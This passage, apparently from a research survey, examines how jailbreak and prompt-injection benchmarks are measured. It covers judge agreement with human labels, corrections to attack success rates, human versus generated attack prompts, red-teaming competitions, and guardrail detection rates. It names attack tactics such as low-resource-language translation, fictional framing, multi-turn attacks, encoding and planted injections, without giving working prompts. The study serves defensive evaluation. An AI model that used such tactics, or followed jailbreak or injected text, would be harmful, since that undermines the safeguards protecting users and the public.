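Grouping by seed request doesn't account for the similarity between prompts that use the same tactic on different requests. To account for it, the tester needs a label for each prompt's tactic and enough different tactics to estimate how much results vary between them. Tava's seven broad families would probably be too few.

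## How well do automatic judges agree with people?

Clustered standard errors show how much an attack success rate (ASR) could vary by chance, but they are calculated as if every verdict by the judge were correct. If a judge wrongly marks 10% of safe responses as successes, adding prompts won't remove the error. Researchers usually check for such errors by having people label some of the responses and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts.

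### The main kinds of judge

The simplest judge checks a response against a list of refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same response, but a response can contain none of the phrases and still not help with the request.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples how to sort responses. HarmBench's classifier takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the response as input, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. OpenAI's Moderation tool takes only the response, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

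A general-purpose language model can also act as judge, with one written instruction for all prompts. Some instructions ask only for a verdict. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of criteria, asks whether the response refuses (r is 1 if it does and 0 if not), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The score is

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A response that doesn't refuse and has s = 4 and c = 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response without any specific information that would help with the request, because it counts as a refusal under the judge's instructions.

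The fourth kind of judge is a language model with a separate rubric for each prompt. In DiagSafe, a model called Hy3 wrote the rubrics. Each rubric has 4.5 safety items on average. Each item describes a harm that a response to that prompt might contain and lists exemptions, such as general discussion of the subject. A response is unsafe if at least one item applies and no exemption covers it. JADES, another judge, splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers them.

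*What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. To judge whether attacks succeeded, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 checked for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotation, and some used more than one method. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. In many papers, the choice of judge therefore determines what counts as a successful attack.

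### One attack, three success rates

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translated the requests into languages for which models have little training data. These are its results over the 150 combinations of request and model:

| Judge | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
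| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria | 4 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the final responses and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request.

The attack produced several responses per request. The phrase list and the Qwen3 judge checked all of them, while the classifier checked only one, which another model had picked. This difference may explain part of the classifier's result but not the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%.

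The judges differ in more than strictness. For an attack that places the request in a fictional story, the classifier found no successes and the Qwen3 judge found 56 in 150. Nobody labelled these responses independently, so the experiment can't show which judge is right. The Qwen3 model had also helped write the prompts for the attack to which it gave the highest success rate, 52.7%.

Scores for conversations also depend on the judge. Li and colleagues cite a MultiBreak result in which switching judges changed the attack success rate (ASR) by nearly 30 percentage points. In some categories, the judges agreed on only 22% of responses.

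### Comparisons with human labels

To validate DiagSafe, Li and colleagues collected human labels for 236 responses and compared them with the verdicts of several judges. They tried each of three language models with a general instruction, with the specification for the prompt's category of harm, and with the prompt's own rubric.

| Type of judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Trained classifiers | 69.1–87.3% |
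| Language model, general instruction | 80.5–87.3% |
| Language model, category specification | 82.6–86.9% |
| Language model, rubric for each prompt | 89.4–95.3% |

Hy3 had the best result, agreeing with the human labels on 225 of the 236 responses (95.34%). Its 95% confidence interval is about 92–97%, compared with 82–91% for the best judges without rubrics, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

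However, Hy3 had also written the rubrics. With the same rubrics, the other two models agreed with people on 211 and 213 responses, only five and seven more than the best classifier. Rubrics raised all three models' agreement with people by 5 to 9 percentage points over the general instruction, but a benchmark maker who uses a different model shouldn't expect 95% agreement. The check also doesn't show whether Hy3 is lenient towards its successor, Hy4-Preview, which Li and colleagues tested later.

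Rubrics also made the judges more consistent with one another. Any two of the three models gave the same verdict on 93–95% of responses when they had the rubrics, and on 80–91% when they had only the general instruction.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two existing sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from their methods. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The JADES team created the first set, but JADES also led on the second, which came from the team behind a competing judge.

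*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes that competitor, a judge that extracts the parts of a response that bear on the harmful request, refines the selection over several rounds, and then gives a verdict. On the 330 responses, which are harder to judge because they contain no explicit refusals, its verdicts matched the human labels 97.3% of the time. The final step alone, applied to the full response, matched them 87.9% of the time. Removing irrelevant text evidently helps, since jailbreak prompts often make models produce a lot of it.

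StrongREJECT scored very differently in the two studies, although both used the same 330 responses. Its F1, which penalises both missed jailbreaks and false alarms, was 37.5% in the test by Huang, Zhang and colleagues and 85.0% in Mu's. The first test ran StrongREJECT's criteria on GPT-4o mini, and the second ran them on a version of Qwen3.8-27B without refusal training. The randomness settings also differed, but the difference in model is the more likely cause. A validation result therefore applies to a particular model with a particular instruction, and benchmark makers have to repeat the check after changing either.

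### Why high agreement can hide a poor judge

People counted 73 successes among those 330 responses. One judge in the JailMeter comparison, built on the classifier Llama Guard, labelled none of them as successes but still agreed with the human labels 77.9% of the time, because most of the attacks had failed. The judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark overcounted successes. Its published precision and recall imply that it reported 305, an ASR of 92% compared with 22% from the human labels.

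The problem gets worse as successes become rarer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, one researcher labelled 1,040 responses that two Llama models gave to the same attack, and found 48 successes (4.6%). The table shows four of the study's eight judges, with agreement and ASR calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Successes found | False alarms | ASR | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
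| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% | 96.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% | 97.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% | 92.3% |

A judge that never reported a success would agree with the human labels 95.4% of the time, more often than OpenAI Moderation does. Of the four judges, Moderation still gives the attack success rate (ASR) closest to the one from the human labels, because its 45 false alarms roughly cancel out the 35 successes it missed. A judge may therefore be poor even if its agreement rate is high or its ASR is close to the human one.

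Cohen's kappa is a better summary because it subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI Moderation's kappa was 0.21. The best judge, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes/no verdict, reached 0.81.

All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. A tester with little time for human review could therefore start with the responses on which several judges disagree.

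When a judge gives scores, the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the cut-off for success. For one judge that rated responses from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only ratings of 5 did.

### How judging errors change the ASR

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it also marks as successes. If α is the true success rate, real successes contribute TPR × α to the reported ASR and false alarms contribute FPR × (1 − α). Therefore

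expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models look different. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The table gives the expected results for 100 responses from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
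| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Real successes marked as successes | 45 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Failed attacks marked as successes | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported ASR | 60% | 46% |

Model B looks 14 points safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on Model B's responses than on the other model's. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on both models wouldn't reveal this.

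If the judge had the same TPR and FPR for both models, the expected order would be right, but the gap between the models would shrink:

reported gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 16.

False alarms matter most for safe models, as they do when a benchmark's maker selects successful prompts. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 gives an expected ASR of about 5.9%. Allowing several attempts per request gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

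In practice, error rates differ between models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the HarmBench classifier found 17 of the 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, mostly because it missed responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, and 32 of those were refusals, mainly of requests about bombs and other weapons. Because of these errors, the two judges ranked the models in opposite orders, as described earlier. The classifier gave Llama 2 an ASR of 4.4% and Llama 3 an ASR of 1.9%, while Moderation gave them 3.5% and 7.7%, and the human labels gave them 4.2% and 5.0%.

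Chouldechova and colleagues cite another case, in which two judges often labelled a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target model, which jailbreak studies seldom do.

### Correcting the score with human labels

Solving the formula above for α gives a corrected rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

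This is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50% for model A and (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 50% for model B.

The tester has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a sample of responses labelled by both people and the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that studies usually report a single figure without a confidence interval. This can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 of model A's responses, and the tester estimated its error rates from 50 real successes and 50 failed attacks. The uncorrected ASR would be 60%, with an interval of about 57–63%, which excludes the true value. The corrected rate would be 50%, with an interval of about 36–64%.

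The correction also gives a negative rate if the reported ASR is below the estimated FPR. It can make a comparison between models less accurate if the tester uses the same error rates for every model. For example, pooling the HarmBench classifier's errors on the two Llama models gives corrected rates of 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. This widens the gap between them from 2.5 points to 4.5, although Llama 3's rate is slightly higher according to the human labels.

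Prediction-powered inference is a correction that doesn't require the two error rates. The tester runs the judge on a large set of N responses, has people label a smaller random sample of n, and calculates

corrected ASR = judge's ASR on the N responses + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the n responses.

Both labels and verdicts are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second term measures how far the judge's ASR is too high or too low on the labelled sample. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the standard error is

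√(variance of the verdicts / N + variance of the differences / n).

Suppose a judge marks 30% of 2,000 responses as successes. In another 200 responses, drawn in the same way, the judge marks 60 as successes and people mark 44. The judge's rate on this sample is 16/200, or 8 percentage points, higher than people's, so the corrected ASR is 22%.

The gain over using the human labels alone depends on how often the judge is right. In this example, the judge and the people might disagree on 28 of the 200 responses, with 22 marked as successes only by the judge and 6 only by the people. A better judge might disagree with the people on only 10, split 7 and 3, and mark 24% of the large set as successes.

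| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 22% | ± 5.7 points |
| Labels plus a judge with 86% agreement | 22% | ± 5.4 points |
| Labels plus a judge with 95% agreement | 22% | ± 3.6 points |

The weaker judge adds almost nothing. With the better one, 200 labels give about as precise an estimate as 500 would without a judge.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is correct on average for samples of any size if the two sets of responses are independent. The labelled responses must also represent the ones the tester wants to measure. A sample from another model won't represent them, and a sample of only suspicious responses won't either unless the tester reweights it.

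Very small samples remain a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few labels, and its software requires at least 15. Even 15 may be too few for a safe model. If 5% of attacks succeed, there is a 46% chance that 15 randomly chosen responses will include no successful attacks.

The tester also needs a separate sample for each model. If DiagSafe's 236 labelled responses came evenly from the 11 models in the main test, each model would have about 21. That meets the minimum but is too few to tell whether the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

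### How well people agree with one another

All these checks treat the human labels as correct, but people also disagree with each other. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four models that accept both text and images. Nine people rated the harmfulness of the English responses from 1 to 5, and nine others rated the Spanish ones, for a total of 52,272 ratings.

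For the same ratings, the study reports agreement of 0.974 by Gwet's AC2 and 0.533 by Krippendorff's alpha. Its detailed table gives AC2 as 0.874, which is probably the correct figure because AC2 was 0.869 for the text-only prompts and 0.878 for those with images. Even with the lower figure, agreement looks excellent by AC2 but only moderate by alpha.

Both can be true because the two measures define chance agreement differently. Suppose two people label 100 responses as safe or harmful. They agree that 92 are safe and 2 are harmful. Each also marks as harmful 3 responses that the other marks as safe. They agree on 94% of the responses, and each marks 5% as harmful.

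Alpha takes chance agreement from how often people use each label. Two people who mark 5% of responses as harmful at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so 94% is only a small improvement:

(0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

AC1, the version of AC2 for simple yes/no labels, assumes that little agreement is due to chance when one label is rare. It puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%:

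(0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.93.

The high value reflects the many responses that are obviously safe, and the low one reflects the few that might be harmful. Between them, the two people marked 8 responses as harmful, but they agreed on only 2 of those. The ASR depends on these 8 responses. It is 2% if both people must consider a response harmful, 5% using either person's labels alone, and 8% if one person's label is enough.

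Ford and colleagues attribute the low alpha to this kind of imbalance, since most responses from the safer models were harmless. But alpha was higher within each language (0.785 for English and 0.670 for Spanish) than for all the ratings together. The overall alpha may therefore be low partly because it combines two groups of people who rated different responses.

AC2 gives partial credit for similar ratings, so it counts a 1 and a 2 on the researchers' five-point scale as near agreement. But they counted every rating above 1 as a successful attack, so two people who gave a 1 and a 2 disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded. People gave exactly the same rating only 65.7% of the time. The figure was 52.2% for Pixtral Large, the model with the highest ASR, and 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest.

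Using separate groups of raters also makes it harder to compare languages. The overall ASR was 27.8% in English and 22.6% in Spanish, which could mean that the models were safer in Spanish or that the Spanish-speaking raters were more lenient. Ford and colleagues point out that general leniency would lower every model's ASR. Pixtral Large's ASR fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish, but Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%. Leniency therefore can't be the only explanation, though the two groups may still have judged particular kinds of harm differently.

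People may also disagree because they apply different definitions. The labels for Mu's first set distinguish failed, partly successful and successful attacks, and Mu counted the partly successful ones as successes. In the second set, an attack succeeds only if the response is complete, clear and on topic. A partial answer to a harmful request therefore counts as a success in the first set and a failure in the second, so agreement with people means something different in each.

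Human labels also depend on what the annotator knows. The researcher who labelled the 1,040 responses for *What Counts as Attack Success?* notes that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. A second annotator with different expertise might have labelled some of these responses differently.

Errors in the human labels limit what a validation study can show. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will agree with only 95% of them. A judge that repeats the annotators' mistakes will score higher than the perfect one.

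## Do generated prompts and their levels match what people write and perceive?

Researchers can check a benchmark's prompts as well as its verdicts. They have often compared prompts from attacker models with those from human attackers, but they have hardly ever asked readers whether the prompts labelled hard seem harder than the rest.

### The same requests, written by people and by models

A fair comparison of handwritten and generated prompts uses the same requests and the same kind of attack for both. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) comes close to this. For three sets of harmful requests, the researchers wrote one type of prompt both by hand and with their automated method, then tested the prompts on five models. On AdvBench, the generated prompts had a higher attack success rate (ASR), by about 18% on average. On XSTest and MaliciousInstructions, the handwritten prompts had a higher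 ASR, by about 12% and 6%.

The researchers suspect that the automated method often changed the aim of XSTest's requests because they are only five to ten words long and gave it too little context. If so, whether people or models write better prompts depends on the seed requests.

*Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) reports a large advantage for generated prompts on 200 test requests, but only when the attacker model had special training:

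| Prompts | ASR |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1.5% |
| Rewritten by an untrained model | 12.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks from earlier publications | 45.2% |
| Written by a trained attacker model | 81.0% |

The human-written jailbreaks were already published, so developers may have trained their models against them. The 45.2% also can't be a simple count over the same 200 requests, because 45.2% of 200 is 90.4. The trained attacker's prompts succeeded 81.0% of the time against the open-weight model GPT-OSS, but the same prompts succeeded only 33.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap between the trained and untrained attacker models is easier to interpret, and it means that generated prompts vary too much to be compared with human ones as a single group.

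### People against automated attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks by people with attacks by an automated search in 29 scenarios. The attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks. A prompt injection tries to make a model act against its user by planting text in material the model reads.

Together, participants in a public competition succeeded in all 29 scenarios. The search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and revised the attacks, succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. Of the three people who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

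The gap between 75% and 69% amounts to about two scenarios. The 100% for people as a group is also less impressive than it looks, because hundreds of people may have worked on a scenario while the search ran only once. If each of 100 people had just a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges from an online red-teaming platform. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. But users chose whether to automate, and only 5.2% did. Those who did may have been more skilled, or may have used automation on the challenges that suited it best, so we can't attribute the whole difference to automation.

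An older paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), found that human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defences that had kept the success rate of automated attacks below 10%. However, the human attackers could send several messages and the automated attacks used only one, so the difference may come from the length of the conversation.

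### Style and tactics

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses 2.2 million conversations collected from public chatbots, a sharing site and two hacking events. It compares jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and readability. The difference was negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons.

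The largest difference was in length, with a Cliff's delta of 0.20. Leaving out ties, this means a random message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from an ordinary conversation 60% of the time and shorter 40% of the time.

This suggests that people rarely write anything like the Level 3 prompts in Strata-Sword, which can require more than three steps of reasoning. But Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automatic tool rated the user's text as toxic. This method could count an insult as an attempt and miss a polite, well-disguised request for help with a crime, so the study may have missed many of the most elaborate human prompts. It also didn't compare human prompts with generated ones.

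People and models seem to use broadly similar tactics. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labelled the techniques in conversations from a red-teaming challenge. Most conversations combined several techniques, and the most common one used alone was to give the request a harmless-looking context. In the generated prompts of Hossain and colleagues, context-setting and role play were the most frequent tactics in all 13 attack categories. The two studies used different lists of tactics, so the comparison is rough. Some of the similarity is also expected, because the strategies that Hossain and colleagues used originally came from tactics in real users' conversations.

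Human and machine attacks are becoming harder to separate. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) found that attacker models did better with strategies from experienced human red teamers, especially against well-protected models. In the other direction, *Guarding the Guardrails* classed the technique used in 51 of its conversations as an automatic attack.

Prompts that don't resemble human writing can also be useful in a benchmark. Panfilov and colleagues point out that human testers often miss effective inputs that don't read like natural text. Leaving these inputs out would make a benchmark a more realistic test against ordinary users, but a less complete one against attackers who use software.

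### Prompts from public competitions

The AI security company Gray Swan gets its attacks from people. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, draws on 19 red-teaming competitions held since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. Participants attack models without knowing which ones they are. Gray Swan's researchers use attacks from the competitions in benchmarks and keep the benchmark items private.

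In the challenge of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. A collection of the successful attacks could therefore reflect the habits of a fairly small group, as the Anthropic crowdworkers' attacks did.

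Prompts from competitions can be cheap. In a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 in prizes, and participants found 62,000 successful attacks on AI agents. That is about $2.77 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the event, though many of the attacks may be near-copies.

People's main advantage over a fixed set of generated prompts is that they adapt to current models and aren't limited to one attacker model's habits. But the rules of a competition shape what people write. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, longer prompts scored lower, and the shortest successful prompt in each challenge won $200, so its prompts are probably shorter than those of attackers who have no reason to be brief.

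Ranking a model on attacks that already succeeded against it in a competition is also unfair, for the same reason that benchmark makers should not test models they used to develop the benchmark.

### How much the source of the prompts changes the result

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen prompts before they reach a chat model, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Young reports detection rates of 54–91% for the public prompts and 3–50% for the new ones. But the figures for individual models, which cover nine of the ten, range from 51% to 91% for the public prompts and from 24% to 51% for the new ones. The 3% probably refers to one category of new prompts, on which the models were wrong 96.8% of the time.

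These figures are the percentage of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a guardrail classified correctly. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only ten of the new ones are. A guardrail that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, so part of the drop comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set.

Young also reports each model's accuracy on harmless prompts. Assuming that this accuracy was the same in both groups, we can estimate how many of the harmful prompts each model detected:

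| Guardrail model | All public | All new | Harmful public | Harmful new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | about 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | about 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |

Qwen3Guard's drop of about 60 points remains, far more than the margin of error of about 8 points for 145 prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop nearly disappears because the model missed most harmful prompts from both sources. Qwen3Guard also fell in the ranking, from the best published score on the public prompts to the fifth best of nine on the new ones.

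Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts also differ in style. Young wrote them for the study and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles that seemed likely to succeed. The study has too few new prompts, with only ten in several categories, to show how well guardrails handle new attacks in general. But it does show that a guardrail's score on public prompts can be a poor predictor of its performance on prompts from another source.

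### Have people rated the difficulty levels?

Strata-Sword, DiagSafe and OPTIMUS all assign difficulty levels before testing, but none reports asking people whether the levels were right.

Zhao and colleagues relied on their own criteria for Strata-Sword. For DiagSafe, Li and colleagues had people review 252 scoring rubrics, as well as samples of the prompts and responses. The reviewers found all but one of the rubrics reasonable. None of these reviews covered difficulty.

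Hossain and colleagues had two experts check the attack categories of 300 prompts, and the experts agreed with each other on 72.6% of them. The experts didn't rate the tiers, and the researchers list the lack of human evaluation of the generated prompts as a limitation. A language model rated prompts on five-point scales for harmfulness and closeness to the seed request, but this compares one automatic measure with another and doesn't show how people see the prompts.

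### Why readers and models may disagree

A model can miss a disguised harmful request that is obvious to a reader. The annotators of Young's new prompts agreed closely on which ones a guardrail should block (Cohen's kappa of 0.89), yet most guardrails missed most of them. The annotators didn't rate how hard the harm was to see, so their agreement doesn't directly measure difficulty. Some of the prompts also look innocent out of context, including one published question that an honest supplier might ask.

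The reverse can happen when a prompt changes the written form of a request. A person may need several minutes to decode a text that a large model can read easily and refuse. In Bin Safi's experiment, the largest model refused such requests more often than most of the smaller models did. Familiar jailbreak templates may cause a similar mismatch, because they can look elaborate to someone who has never seen one, even though a model has learned to refuse them.

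Two DiagSafe prompts that seem to differ in difficulty each drew unsafe responses from five of the 11 models in the main test, though only three models failed on both. One is a writing task that openly lists the false medical claims to include in an article. The other combines jailbreak techniques over three messages. Most readers would probably recognise the harm in the first more quickly, and the second would rank as harder if difficulty were measured by counting techniques.

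Evidence from ordinary language tests suggests that some of the questions that are hard for models are also hard for people. When Phang and colleagues removed the questions that were easy for models, people agreed least on the ones that remained. But some of those questions may have been unclear rather than difficult, and none of them contained a disguised request.

### How to validate the levels

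Difficulty could mean how well a prompt hides its harmful aim, how realistic it is, or how likely a model is to answer it, so raters first need to know which they are judging. These need separate questions, because an encoded text may hide its aim well without looking like anything a person would send. Raters should also write down the request as they understand it, since a confident rater may have misread the prompt.

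The raters should not know a prompt's level, how models responded to it, or whether a person or a model wrote it. Each rater should also see at most one version of a seed request, because someone who has just read the plain version will recognize the request in a disguised one.

For example, 60 seed requests at three levels give 180 prompts. Fifteen raters could be split into three groups of five, with each group reading every seed request at only one level. Each rater would then read 60 prompts, 20 from each level, and every prompt would get five ratings. Adding human-written prompts for some of the same requests would show whether the generated ones seem less realistic.

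Raters also need a trial round. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), three people labelled each query in a sample, and their agreement was only 0.26 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.53 by Gwet's AC1. The researchers repeated the labelling in person, with some new annotators, to explain the guidelines and make sure nobody used AI to answer.

Ford and colleagues recruited three raters from each of three age groups for each language, which is a sensible way to avoid relying on one kind of reader. A study of jailbreak levels should also include experienced red teamers and report their ratings separately, because they recognise tricks that other readers miss.

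Averaging several ratings makes up for some disagreement. If r is the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between prompts, the reliability of the average of k raters is

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r].

With r = 0.4, five raters give a reliability of 0.77.

The researchers can then compare the average ratings with both the assigned levels and the measured difficulty, which should come from models that had no part in building the benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation suits this because it uses only the order of the prompts. If d is the difference between a prompt's two ranks and n is the number of prompts, then without ties

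ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)].

In this invented example, raters scored how well each prompt hides its aim, from 1 to 5, and the researchers tested 20 models:

| Prompt | Assigned level | Average rating | Models that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2.6 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 3.0 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 3.8 | 9 |
| F | 3 | 4.6 | 5 |

The ratings have a correlation of 0.96 with the assigned levels, after an adjustment for ties, but only 0.49 with the number of models that failed. Without the two plain requests at Level 1, which are easy for both readers and models, the correlation with model failures drops to −0.40. A validation study should therefore also report the correlation for the disguised prompts alone.

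Six prompts are far too few for a real study. With 30 prompts, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73. With 180, the interval would be about 0.38 to 0.61, though it would be somewhat wider because prompts share seed requests.

Noise in the ratings and the measured difficulties also lowers the correlation between them. The observed correlation should be roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.77 and the measured difficulties 0.80, a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as about 0.55.

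If people's ratings match the assigned levels but the models' failures don't, the levels describe how well prompts hide their aim from people, and the benchmark's maker shouldn't present them as difficulty levels for models. If the levels match the failures but not the ratings, they are still useful for testing models, but nobody can check them just by reading the prompts.

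## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates (ASRs) may not be comparable even when the prompts are sound and the judge is accurate, because testers use the term for several different quantities. Testers may allow anywhere from one attempt per request to hundreds, and benchmarks may differ in their mix of easy and hard prompts. Either difference can reverse the ranking of two models or two attacks.

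### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for an old treatment and two-year survival for a new one. A higher figure for the new treatment wouldn't show that it works better, because the two figures have different estimands, the statistical term for the quantities being estimated. Adding patients would make each figure more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fair.

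Three choices fix the estimand of an ASR:

- **The success criterion** says which responses count as harmful.
- **The distribution of requests** says which harmful requests matter and how common each kind is.
- **The conditions of attack** say what the attacker knows, how many attempts each request gets, and how the tester combines several verdicts into one.

For a single attempt, the estimand is

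α = probability that s(q, R) = 1,

where q is a request drawn from the distribution, R is the model's response under the chosen conditions, and s is 1 if the response truly meets the criterion. The benchmark's list of requests stands in for the distribution, and the judge stands in for s.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates (ASRs). The quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate, called estimands, must be comparable and relevant to the claim, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its estimand. Judging errors and harmless seed requests can both violate the second condition.

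Two attack success rates from the same procedure may not be comparable, because contamination can change what the test measures. Rates from different procedures can also be comparable. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs separate English and French prompts, but both sets can use the same definition of toxic speech.

Attack success rates (ASRs) with the same name can measure different things. Researchers have used "Top-1 ASR" for both the success rate of the best single attack and the share of requests broken by at least one attack. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, the first measure gives 50% and the second gives 100%.

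### Repeated attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten, 60% for 90 and 98% for 392, even though the model is equally safe in all four cases.

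However, p differs between requests, which affects how fast the ASR rises. Suppose model A always answers 20% of the harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of answering each request on each attempt. The table shows the share of requests on which each model fails at least once.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
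| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 20% | 92% |

Model B is safer against someone who asks once, but model A is safer against someone who keeps trying. A single ASR shows only one of these rankings, though both are correct.

Gray Swan labels its scores for chemical and biological misuse as the "chance of a break within one attempt", so readers know the number of attempts. On the chemical benchmark, Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%. If repeated attempts were independent, the rate after ten attempts could be from 5.7% to 44% for Gemini and from 1.4% to 13% for GPT. The lower limits apply if a few prompts always work and the rest never work, and the upper limits apply if all prompts are equally likely to work. These ranges overlap, so readers can't tell from the scores which model would resist repeated attempts better.

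### Comparisons with unequal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings used to generate the target's responses, had an ASR of 0.89. GCG, which optimises the text of the prompt, had an ASR of 0.31. But the testers drew 392 responses per request for Generation Exploitation and passed the highest-scoring one to the judge, whereas they drew one response per request for GCG.

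The 58-point gap therefore doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the stronger attack. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the prompts it produces during its search.

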